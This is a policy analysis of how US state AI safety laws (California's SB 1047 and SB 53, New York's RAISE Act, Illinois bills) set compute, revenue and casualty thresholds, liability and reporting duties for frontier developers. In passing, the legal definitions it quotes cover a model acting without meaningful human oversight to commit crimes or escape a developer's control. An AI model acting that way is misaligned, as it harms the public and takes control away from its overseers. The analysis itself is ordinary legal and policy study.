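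A single rate may also not hold for training runs of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If much of the sixfold gain comes from such methods, the estimate in the last row of the table is too low, because some of the improvement would disappear as the run shrank. A small lab would then need more than $320,000 to copy a 10^26 model from 2023, though probably far less than $70 million.

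Legislators shouldn't necessarily lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler list reasons to move it in either direction. It should rise if regulators learn that models just above it are fairly harmless. Another reason to raise it is that, as computing gets cheaper, it covers smaller companies, for which the duties are a heavier burden. The right direction depends on whether the danger lies in a fixed level of ability or in being ahead of everyone else. The help a student needs to make a virus stays the same from year to year, which argues for lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. A new ability that nobody has learned to defend against is dangerous mainly at the frontier, so for that kind of danger the threshold should follow the best models, however much compute they take.

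### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which mainly responded to an OpenAI proposal for limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Until then, critics of a fixed threshold had usually complained that it would soon cover too many models.

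According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's statement adds that "in many cases they used considerably less", and a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. These models are therefore below the threshold whether computing is counted California's way or Heim and Koessler's.

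This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best models will always be the biggest. Anthropic can afford larger runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 140 times Heim and Koessler's price for a run of 10^26 operations. Much of that money must go to serving customers and to research. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but the thousands of experiments that lead to a better method don't count towards any one model's total.

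Kaplan pointed out that outsiders had also overestimated the compute behind Claude. This is a problem for a measure that supporters value because others can check it. Data centre operators may know how much computing a customer bought, but they can't easily tell how much of it went into a particular model.

"Most" allows for exceptions. In the same forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models exceeded 10^26 operations and that several of its mid-range models didn't.

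### Duties on the company and duties for each model

The exceptions matter in law because, under SB 53, anyone who has trained or started training even one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. If Nesov is right, Anthropic remains covered no matter how many of its other models are below the threshold.

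Other duties apply model by model. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model, so SB 53 requires no report on it, even if it is better at biology than a larger model that needs one. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models, so the developer's published plan doesn't have to address dangers from the smaller model. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but a company could legally stop doing so for its smaller models.

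The gap is wider for a company that has never exceeded 10^26. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue matches the best Claude models at 9 × 10^25 operations. It would not be a frontier developer, and its revenue wouldn't matter, because SB 53 applies the revenue test only to companies that meet the compute test. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the same order, in which developers that meet only the compute test must provide a basic transparency report and those that also meet the revenue test must fulfill the full set of duties.

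Legislators could instead base the trigger on a company's spending. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute test and would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the bill would cover models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations while leaving out companies with small budgets. However, spending is easier to disguise than computation, and the four-person company fine-tuning a free model on virology data would escape this test as well.

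California has an early chance to reconsider its definitions, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review them every year and advise the legislature, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour a compute threshold, but the department must weigh them against the purpose of the review, which is to keep the definition focused on frontier models. The department closed its public consultation on June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure.

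State officials are already considering broader rules. In a November 2026 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, the Governor of California recommends baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow.

The disclosure also affects international proposals that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, on the theory that nobody could train a dangerous model without one. The forum user backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may already be big enough. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If a leading model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and new methods have since cut that by a factor of three, reproducing it would still take 10^26 operations, which would be hard to hide.

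### Ability that never enters the count

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but many models now perform better if they are allowed to reason at length before answering. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, a 200-token answer takes about 4 × 10^13 operations. A thousand attempts at the same question, with 20,000 tokens of reasoning each, take about 4 × 10^18 operations, or 100,000 times as many.

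The extra attempts help most when a user can easily tell which one worked. If each attempt at breaking into a computer has an independent 1% chance of success, a thousand attempts will almost certainly include one that works, and the attacker will know which. For a biological weapon, checking each attempt could take weeks in a laboratory, so the danger grows more slowly. To account for improvements of this kind, Heim and Koessler propose testing models with every enhancement switched on, but this only covers models the filter has already caught.

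Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, creates a different gap because it takes much less computing than learning everything from raw text. A company might use 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model that it keeps for internal use, then sell a small one distilled from it with 5 × 10^25. SB 53 covers the large model. The small one, which is the one the public can use, is probably a new model rather than a "material modification" of the large one, and if so, SB 53 does not cover it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. A rival that distilled Claude by sending it millions of questions could remain outside SB 53 entirely, since it would never have done a frontier training run of its own.

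The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for specialised biological models, which the general threshold would have missed. In 2023, Chinese researchers described a protein model that exceeded it. The model had 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which at six operations per parameter per token comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the limit. The lower threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data. This was a weakness, because a model trained on slightly more ordinary text than biological data would have fallen under the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

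SB 53 has no equivalent to the order's biological threshold. It applies to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for general use, so a model that only reads and writes DNA would probably be exempt at any size. In February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, the Arc Institute in California released Evo 2, a genome model with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, more than twenty times the order's biological threshold and about a fiftieth of SB 53's threshold. As a precaution, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Including those genomes in place of an equal amount of other DNA would not have changed the compute figure.

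## California's SB 1047: a ban and liability tied to critical harm

In 2024 California nearly adopted a much stricter mass-casualty trigger than the one it later enacted in SB 53. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have banned the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm and let the state sue developers who broke its rules. Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

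### "Mass casualties" without a number

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines four kinds of "critical harm" that a model might cause or materially enable:

1. Someone creates or uses a CBRN weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The model must carry out the attacks or give precise instructions for them.
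3. A model acting with limited human oversight does something that would be a crime if a human did it, with casualties or damage on the same scale.
4. Some other grave harm to public safety occurs that is comparably severe.

The bill sets a $500 million threshold for damage but doesn't specify a number of casualties or whether injured people count as casualties, as they do under US launch law. Other parts of US law suggest very different numbers. One federal statute on violent crime defines a mass killing as three or more deaths in a single incident. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at about $13 million, which would make $500 million equivalent to about 38 deaths. Later AI bills set the number at 50 or 100.

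The omission would rarely have mattered for biological weapons, because an epidemic would exceed any plausible threshold. But if a model had caused a smaller disaster, such as shutting down a hospital network and causing 15 deaths and $50 million in damage, the outcome of the case would have depended on how a judge interpreted "mass."

The bill's definition of critical harm excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a model covered by the bill. An earlier draft had a broader exception for any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) pointed out that this might exempt stabbings by a robot, because its maker could have stabbed people without it. Legislators therefore limited the exception to information.

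### Which models it covered

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud computing prices. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to exceed the cost threshold, making it the stricter of the two.

From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost figure. The agency could therefore have raised the effective threshold but not lowered it. If it had learned that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous and reduced the compute figure to include them, the law still would not have covered them, because they would have cost only about $7 million to train.

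A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the drafters mostly wanted the original developer to stay responsible.

The committee doubted that this was feasible. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By these figures, training GPT-4 took 65 million times as many tokens as it takes to begin changing a model's behaviour. The original developer would have had to anticipate everything that others could do to its model with almost a third of the computing power used to create it.

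The final wording also seems to leave a gap. A fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy whose safeguards someone removed for $1,000 was neither a new covered model nor clearly a derivative. This may have been a drafting error. Even so, the original developer's safety plan had to address later modifications, and harm that the original model had materially enabled still counted.

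### What the threshold triggered

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that an earlier version of the shutdown duty would make it hard to release models openly, and the later version applied only to copies under the developer's control.

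Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling critical harm, keep detailed records of the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. But the ban depended on whether an unreasonable risk remained, so a model that could help make a nerve agent might still have been lawful to release if its safeguards were good enough.

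The ban also covered a developer's internal use of a model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. A developer that kept a dangerous model off the market could not have let its own engineers use it to write software.

No official had to approve a release. The developer first judged whether the model could be released, and the attorney general could challenge that judgement in court. The attorney general could seek civil penalties only when a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill capped these penalties at 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model with a computing cost of $100 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, and could ask a court for an injunction over any violation, even if nobody had been hurt, which could have worked as a blocking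 order.

### Whether a developer can judge the risk

The Chamber of Commerce called an early version of the bill a catch-22. Developers could escape most duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities, but they had to do so before training the model, when there was nothing to test. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption. The final bill required developers to write a plan before training and assess the model afterwards.

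A harder objection was that nobody knew how to make the assessment well. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it couldn't support the bill as it stood. The company had spent months writing its own safety policy, but found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It feared that officials with no experience of building frontier models would write the wrong practices into law.

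The committee that handled the bill in June answered that the required assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do. This reply is fair as far as testing goes, because Anthropic's policy depended on judging whether each new model could cause a catastrophe, and the company called that policy effective.

But capability tests don't show whether a risk is unreasonable. In negligence cases, US courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a $100,000 safeguard would prevent a 1-in-1,000 chance of $500 million in damage, its expected benefit is $500,000, so leaving it out is unreasonable. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit is only $5,000. In 2024, nobody could have told a developer which probability was right.

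The bill partly avoided this problem by having courts judge developers on their conduct. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies. But as worded, the release ban did not depend on reasonable care, so a developer that tested thoroughly and missed a serious danger would still have broken the law by releasing the model.

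### Deterrence and its limits

Anthropic's alternative was to let companies write their own protocols. Before any harm, the state would mostly make sure that companies published a protocol, followed it and told the truth about it. Otherwise, it could step in only if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe did happen and a weak protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist had carried out the attack.

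That goes further than the law usually does for toolmakers. In its letter, Anthropic accepted that a laptop manufacturer shouldn't be liable for an attack someone planned on its laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented the misuse. It argued that AI is different because developers can train a model to refuse. It also thought deterrence would suit sceptics, who could ignore dangers they didn't believe in if they accepted the financial risk.

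Liability can't cost a company more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is $50 million. A $200 million safeguard that eliminated the risk would be well worth it for society, but the company would expect to save money by leaving it out. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It gets worse as the potential harm grows, so deterrence is weakest for the largest catastrophes.

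The leading developers have become much richer since 2024. In May 2026 the AI policy newsletter Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $900 billion. But a valuation is not cash, and it would probably collapse if the company were to blame for a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters if insurers charged careless developers more, but the largest disasters could bankrupt the insurer too.

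Rules that apply before any harm don't depend on a company's wealth in this way, which is the best argument for the ban. The legislature ended up with a mixture. It dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, narrowed the penalties that could apply before harm, and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to its liability. In a letter to Newsom that August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain and still worried about injunctions before any harm. A letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the changes but found substantial problems with the bill's underlying design.

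### The veto and the small-model objection

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

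The complaint about settings fits many AI harms, such as a biased hiring tool, better than it fits mass-casualty attacks. A terrorist who asks a chatbot about pathogens is not using it in a setting that a regulator can inspect. Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the veto with a similar argument in his newsletter, thezvi, writing that if developers build unsafe systems, the state has no way to enforce limits on what people do with them.

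SB 1047 did have the gap in coverage described in the small-model objection. The bill would have missed the genome model Evo 2 and, going by Kaplan's disclosure, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The agency could not have closed this gap by lowering the compute threshold, because the $100 million floor was fixed.

The objection is a weak reason for a veto, though. If small models are also dangerous, a legislature should extend the law to them or address them another way, and the veto left the large models uncovered as well. A law that covers only the largest models can still provide early warning when a dangerous ability appears in those models first. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the state would have roughly a year to prepare before much smaller developers caught up. The law would not provide this warning for specialised biology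 models, which may become dangerous before any large general-purpose model does.

Newsom might reply that a law with costly duties needs a more accurate threshold than one that only requires disclosure. That would explain why he signed SB 53 a year later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, and it also leaves out small specialised models. Illinois legislators acknowledged the same gap in a 2026 bill, SB 3261 (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). They wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

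### Strict liability above 100 deaths

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute revived the idea of liability for mass harm with a more demanding model bill. A developer would be strictly liable once a catastrophe reached 100 deaths or one of the bill's other thresholds, so a good safety protocol would be no defence. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous however careful people are. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when they have no access to the evidence inside the developer's laboratories.

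Under the bill's text, also from the Future of Life Institute, the deaths can come from a single event or from all of one developer's models over any 12 months. Unlike SB 1047 and SB 53, the bill does not list the ways the harm must occur. A hundred unconnected deaths from bad medical advice could therefore qualify, if a court found that the models had caused them. But the first family to lose someone could not use the act until the toll reached 100.

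The bill applies its compute test to developers rather than individual models. A company that has done one training run above 10^26 operations is liable for any of its general-purpose models capable of catastrophic harm, including smaller ones. This closes part of the gap Newsom described, although the bill doesn't cover developers that have never done such a run. The capability part of the definition is also easy to prove after a disaster, because the model has already caused the harm.

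All frontier developers that contributed to a dangerous model would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them, and that developer could then claim shares from the others. For five years, a developer that released a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or modified version. If the four-person company in the earlier example had fine-tuned such a model on virology data, the original developer would be liable and the company would be exempt.

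Causation would still be disputed. SB 1047 covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", whereas the model bill mostly uses only "caused". A developer whose chatbot had helped a terrorist would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. The model bill also doesn't require developers to carry insurance, even though the Institute describes the possible harm as more than any insurer could cover. Victims of a large enough catastrophe could win in court but collect only a fraction of what the developer owed them.

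### A liability shield above 100 deaths

An Illinois bill used almost the same threshold to protect developers. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February. It defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused either by a CBRN weapon or by a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers would not be liable for such harm unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly.

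To qualify for protection, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements for frontier models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, provided it had a similar protocol. The bill set no minimum safety standard for the protocol. It covered models that exceeded either 10^26 operations or $100 million in computing costs, while SB 1047 required both. The looser test meant that more developers could claim protection.

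Suppose a developer carelessly, but not recklessly, releases a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon. In the table's scenario, the attack injures nobody beyond those it kills, the developer has published the required documents, and a court finds that the model caused the deaths.

| Rule | 90 people killed | 110 people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Families must prove carelessness | Families must prove carelessness |
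| Future of Life Institute model bill | Families must prove carelessness | Developer pays without proof of fault |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Families must prove carelessness | Developer does not pay |

Under SB 3444, the developer would be better off if the attack killed 20 more people. The best argument for such a shield is that the prospect of unlimited claims could drive companies out of a useful industry. US law limits liability for nuclear accidents, but it also makes nuclear operators pay into a fund for victims, and SB 3444 included no such fund.

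Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing the bill and that Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". According to Transformer, Cunningham had described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that it did not support the liability shield. It said that it had testified for the bill because it wanted state rules to fit emerging national standards, and that people had mistaken its silence on the shield for approval.

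SB 3444 never reached a floor vote. After several deadline extensions, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. SB 315 made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so victims seeking compensation would presumably still have to sue under ordinary law.

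## The 50-person threshold in California, New York and Illinois law

California, New York and Illinois now define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. California wrote the definition first, in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York adopted the definition in March 2026 and Illinois in July.

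### The definition, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold. These activities begin long before a model is released. If thieves could copy a model from a poorly protected server, the risk would come from storage. A model used only by the developer's own staff can also pose a catastrophic risk.

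SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". In US securities law, courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. If a California court borrowed that test, the required likelihood would fall as the possible death toll rose. A 1-in-100,000 chance of an epidemic that kills a million people could be material, since the expected toll is 10 deaths. The same chance of an attack that kills 60 people might not be, since the expected toll is 0.0006 deaths.

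SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled". "Materially contribute" probably requires a weaker causal link, because a model can contribute to an attack that would have been possible without it. California juries apply a similar test in negligence cases, where a "substantial factor" in causing harm must be more than trivial but doesn't have to be the only cause.

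The harm threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices doesn't count. If a cyberattack cost $300 million to repair and reduced the victim's stock market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count.

All of this harm must arise from a single incident of one of the three listed kinds. The clause on cyberattacks and serious crimes applies only when no human meaningfully oversees the model. If a hacker directs a model step by step through an attack that shuts down a hospital, the attack doesn't qualify, however many patients die. It is much more likely to qualify if the hacker only gives the model a target and leaves it to run on its own.

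SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government, such as a military strike, and information that is already public. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

### Three invented attacks

The 50-person threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths. If a model gave an attacker expert-level help in making a nerve agent, and he released it in a railway station, the attack would exceed the threshold if it seriously injured 51 people and killed no one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised catastrophic risks in September 2025 as those that "would result in more than 50 deaths", which would exclude this attack because it omits injuries.

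SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", and the definition could greatly change how many people count toward the threshold. When a Japanese cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, it killed 13 or 14 people and severely injured about 50, by commonly cited counts. Nearly 1,000 others had temporary vision problems. If a model helped someone carry out a similar attack, about 60 people would count, or more than 1,000 if a court treated temporary vision problems as serious injuries.

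Suppose a model helps twenty unconnected groups, and each group kills ten people. The total is 200 deaths, but no single incident comes near the 50-person threshold. The developer might not have to report the attacks either. SB 53 requires a report when someone dies because a model escaped control or someone stole its weights, but it requires one for misuse by an ordinary user only if the harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

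The answer is less clear if one group carries out all twenty attacks with a single set of instructions. The harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, so the attorney general could argue that the incident was the model's assistance and that all twenty attacks arose from it. The bill's history counts against this argument, because the July 2025 version covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and the legislature later deleted "scheme, or course of conduct".

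The single-incident rule has a sensible purpose. Without it, almost any popular product could legally count as a catastrophic risk. A model with 600 million users that contributed to the death of one in ten million of them each year would pass the threshold with 60 deaths. But twenty chemical attacks are at least as good a warning about a model as one attack with 51 victims. The legislature could have let deaths from weapons add up across incidents and kept the rule for everything else.

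In the third case, the attacker asks how to make a poisonous gas, the model repeats instructions from an old chemistry textbook, and 60 people die. SB 53 excludes this risk because the information was publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". But the exclusion applies only to information. If the attacker sent photographs of his failed equipment and the model identified the fault, he would be getting advice that no textbook contains.

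The outcome is less clear when every fact is public but nobody has put the facts together. The committee's September analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens and obtained detailed protocols in less than an hour. Much of that material probably existed in scattered sources. The committee argued that a search engine can point people to information, whereas a frontier model can synthesise it and guide them. On that reasoning, a finished plan is not "substantially similar" to the scattered information it combines.

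The public source also can't be a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same help. This avoids part of the problem Koessler and colleagues warned about, in which every company treats the others' models as the baseline.

### From 100 people to 50

New York and California both initially set the figure at 100. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*, a critical harm under the act had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause damage of $1 billion or more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, lists that bill's threshold as more than 100 people. By September 5, California had reduced its figure to 50.

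Legislators don't seem to have recorded a reason for either number. The July analysis includes the figure of 100 in its summary and definitions but doesn't explain it. The committee's September analysis lists thirteen ways the legislature had narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents. The lower casualty figure is not on the list, perhaps because it made the bill broader. HSE also uses 50 deaths in its criterion for industrial accidents, but the analysis doesn't mention HSE.

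The lower number may have been part of a bargain, since other parts of the definition became narrower over the same two months. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, while the final law covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The table shows how the changes affect three invented cases.

| Case | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
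| One chemical attack seriously injures 51 people | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
| One group carries out twenty chemical attacks and kills ten people in each | Above the threshold | Probably below the threshold |
| A hacker directs a model through a cyberattack that kills 120 people | Above the threshold | Outside the listed ways |

The legislature halved the number of people from 100 to 50 but left the damage figure at $1 billion. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at $13 million. At that value, $1 billion is equivalent to about 77 deaths, which matches neither the original 100 ($1.3 billion) nor the final 50 ($650 million).

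Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 probably made little difference to what developers do. A company testing whether its model could help start an epidemic doesn't need to know which figure applies, because an epidemic would exceed both. The change matters for attacks with a toll between 50 and 100, about the size of the one in Tokyo.

The revenue threshold had a larger effect, and it moved the other way. To avoid overburdening startups, the committee proposed in July that the bill apply only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. By September the figure was $500 million. A developer with $300 million in revenue would have had all the bill's duties under the July proposal. Under the final law, its report on a new model need only contain basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and needn't mention catastrophic risk.

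The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a highly capable model with few staff. The legislature partly conceded the point, acknowledging in its findings that smaller companies may need regulating in future.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. The committee's list supports this, showing that the bill lost its independent audits and that the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough" (quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025).

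### Developers choose their own capability thresholds

In SB 53, the figure of 50 mainly defines the danger that companies' documents have to address. It doesn't determine which companies the law covers or when they must hold a model back. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten matters, including how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, outside assessments and internal use of its models.

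One company could set its threshold at a model that can guide a beginner through every step of making a known virus, and another could set its threshold at a model that halves the time an experienced virologist needs. A model that helps experts but not beginners would reach only the second threshold, yet both companies would comply with the law. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

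Reaching a threshold doesn't legally prevent a model's release either. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model, but the developer decides whether to release it. The July draft would have required a developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons. The final law requires only summaries of the developer's assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework.

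Once a company has published its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report a deadly incident breaks the law but doesn't face the penalty.

Enforcing a company's own promises gives it a reason to keep them vague. If a framework commits the company to testing every model for five specific dangers, the attorney general can check whether it did, but a commitment to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

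Anthropic, which supported the bill, was more worried about companies abandoning their promises. It argued in a letter to the committee that, without a legal duty, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53 does make it harder for a company to abandon its promises quietly, but it does less to encourage a company to tighten thresholds that were too lenient from the start.

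Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The July draft of SB 53 counted any theft of a model's weights as an incident, but the final law counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report a theft by a foreign intelligence service unless someone was hurt as a result.

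The whistleblower protections use the same 50-person definition but apply it more broadly, to any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including models trained with less than 10^26 operations. A safety employee could therefore warn the attorney general about a dangerous small model that the company's framework doesn't have to cover. Contractors have no such protection, because the legislature removed them from the bill between July and September.

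### What New York dropped

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and a bill amending it on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original provisions with text close to SB 53, including the threshold of more than 50 people. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The version of the RAISE Act the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. It also required an annual independent safety review, according to the Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*. The amended text contains neither provision. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for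 later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York's amendment halved the number of victims in the definition but also removed the strictest duty attached to it. A 100-death threshold for a ban restricts developers much more than a 50-death threshold for having to publish a plan.

The amendment also changed which companies have the full duties. The original act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amended act instead uses California's test of more than $500 million in revenue. A startup that has spent $150 million on training a model above 10^26 operations but has earned only $50 million would have had to publish a safety plan under the original act. Under the amended act, it only has to publish a basic report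 on the model and report incidents.

The one kind of ban that remains prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the state's costs. The statement lists the developer's addresses, major owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day. The state cannot penalise a developer for releasing a model that it knows to be dangerous unless the release breaks the developer's own framework or another law.

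New York has a stronger regulator than California. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. The office can also write rules to implement the act and consider extra reporting requirements. It probably can't restore the ban or change the 50-person threshold, because either change would alter the act rather than implement it.

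### What Illinois added

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same 10^26 coverage threshold and the same revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing a core template. The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but doesn't require developers to publish a framework until a year later.

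The Illinois act's main addition is a yearly audit of the developer's compliance, starting January 1, 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls this a safety audit of frontier models, but the auditor can report full compliance even if the company has set a very lenient threshold for biological weapons, as long as the company applied it correctly.

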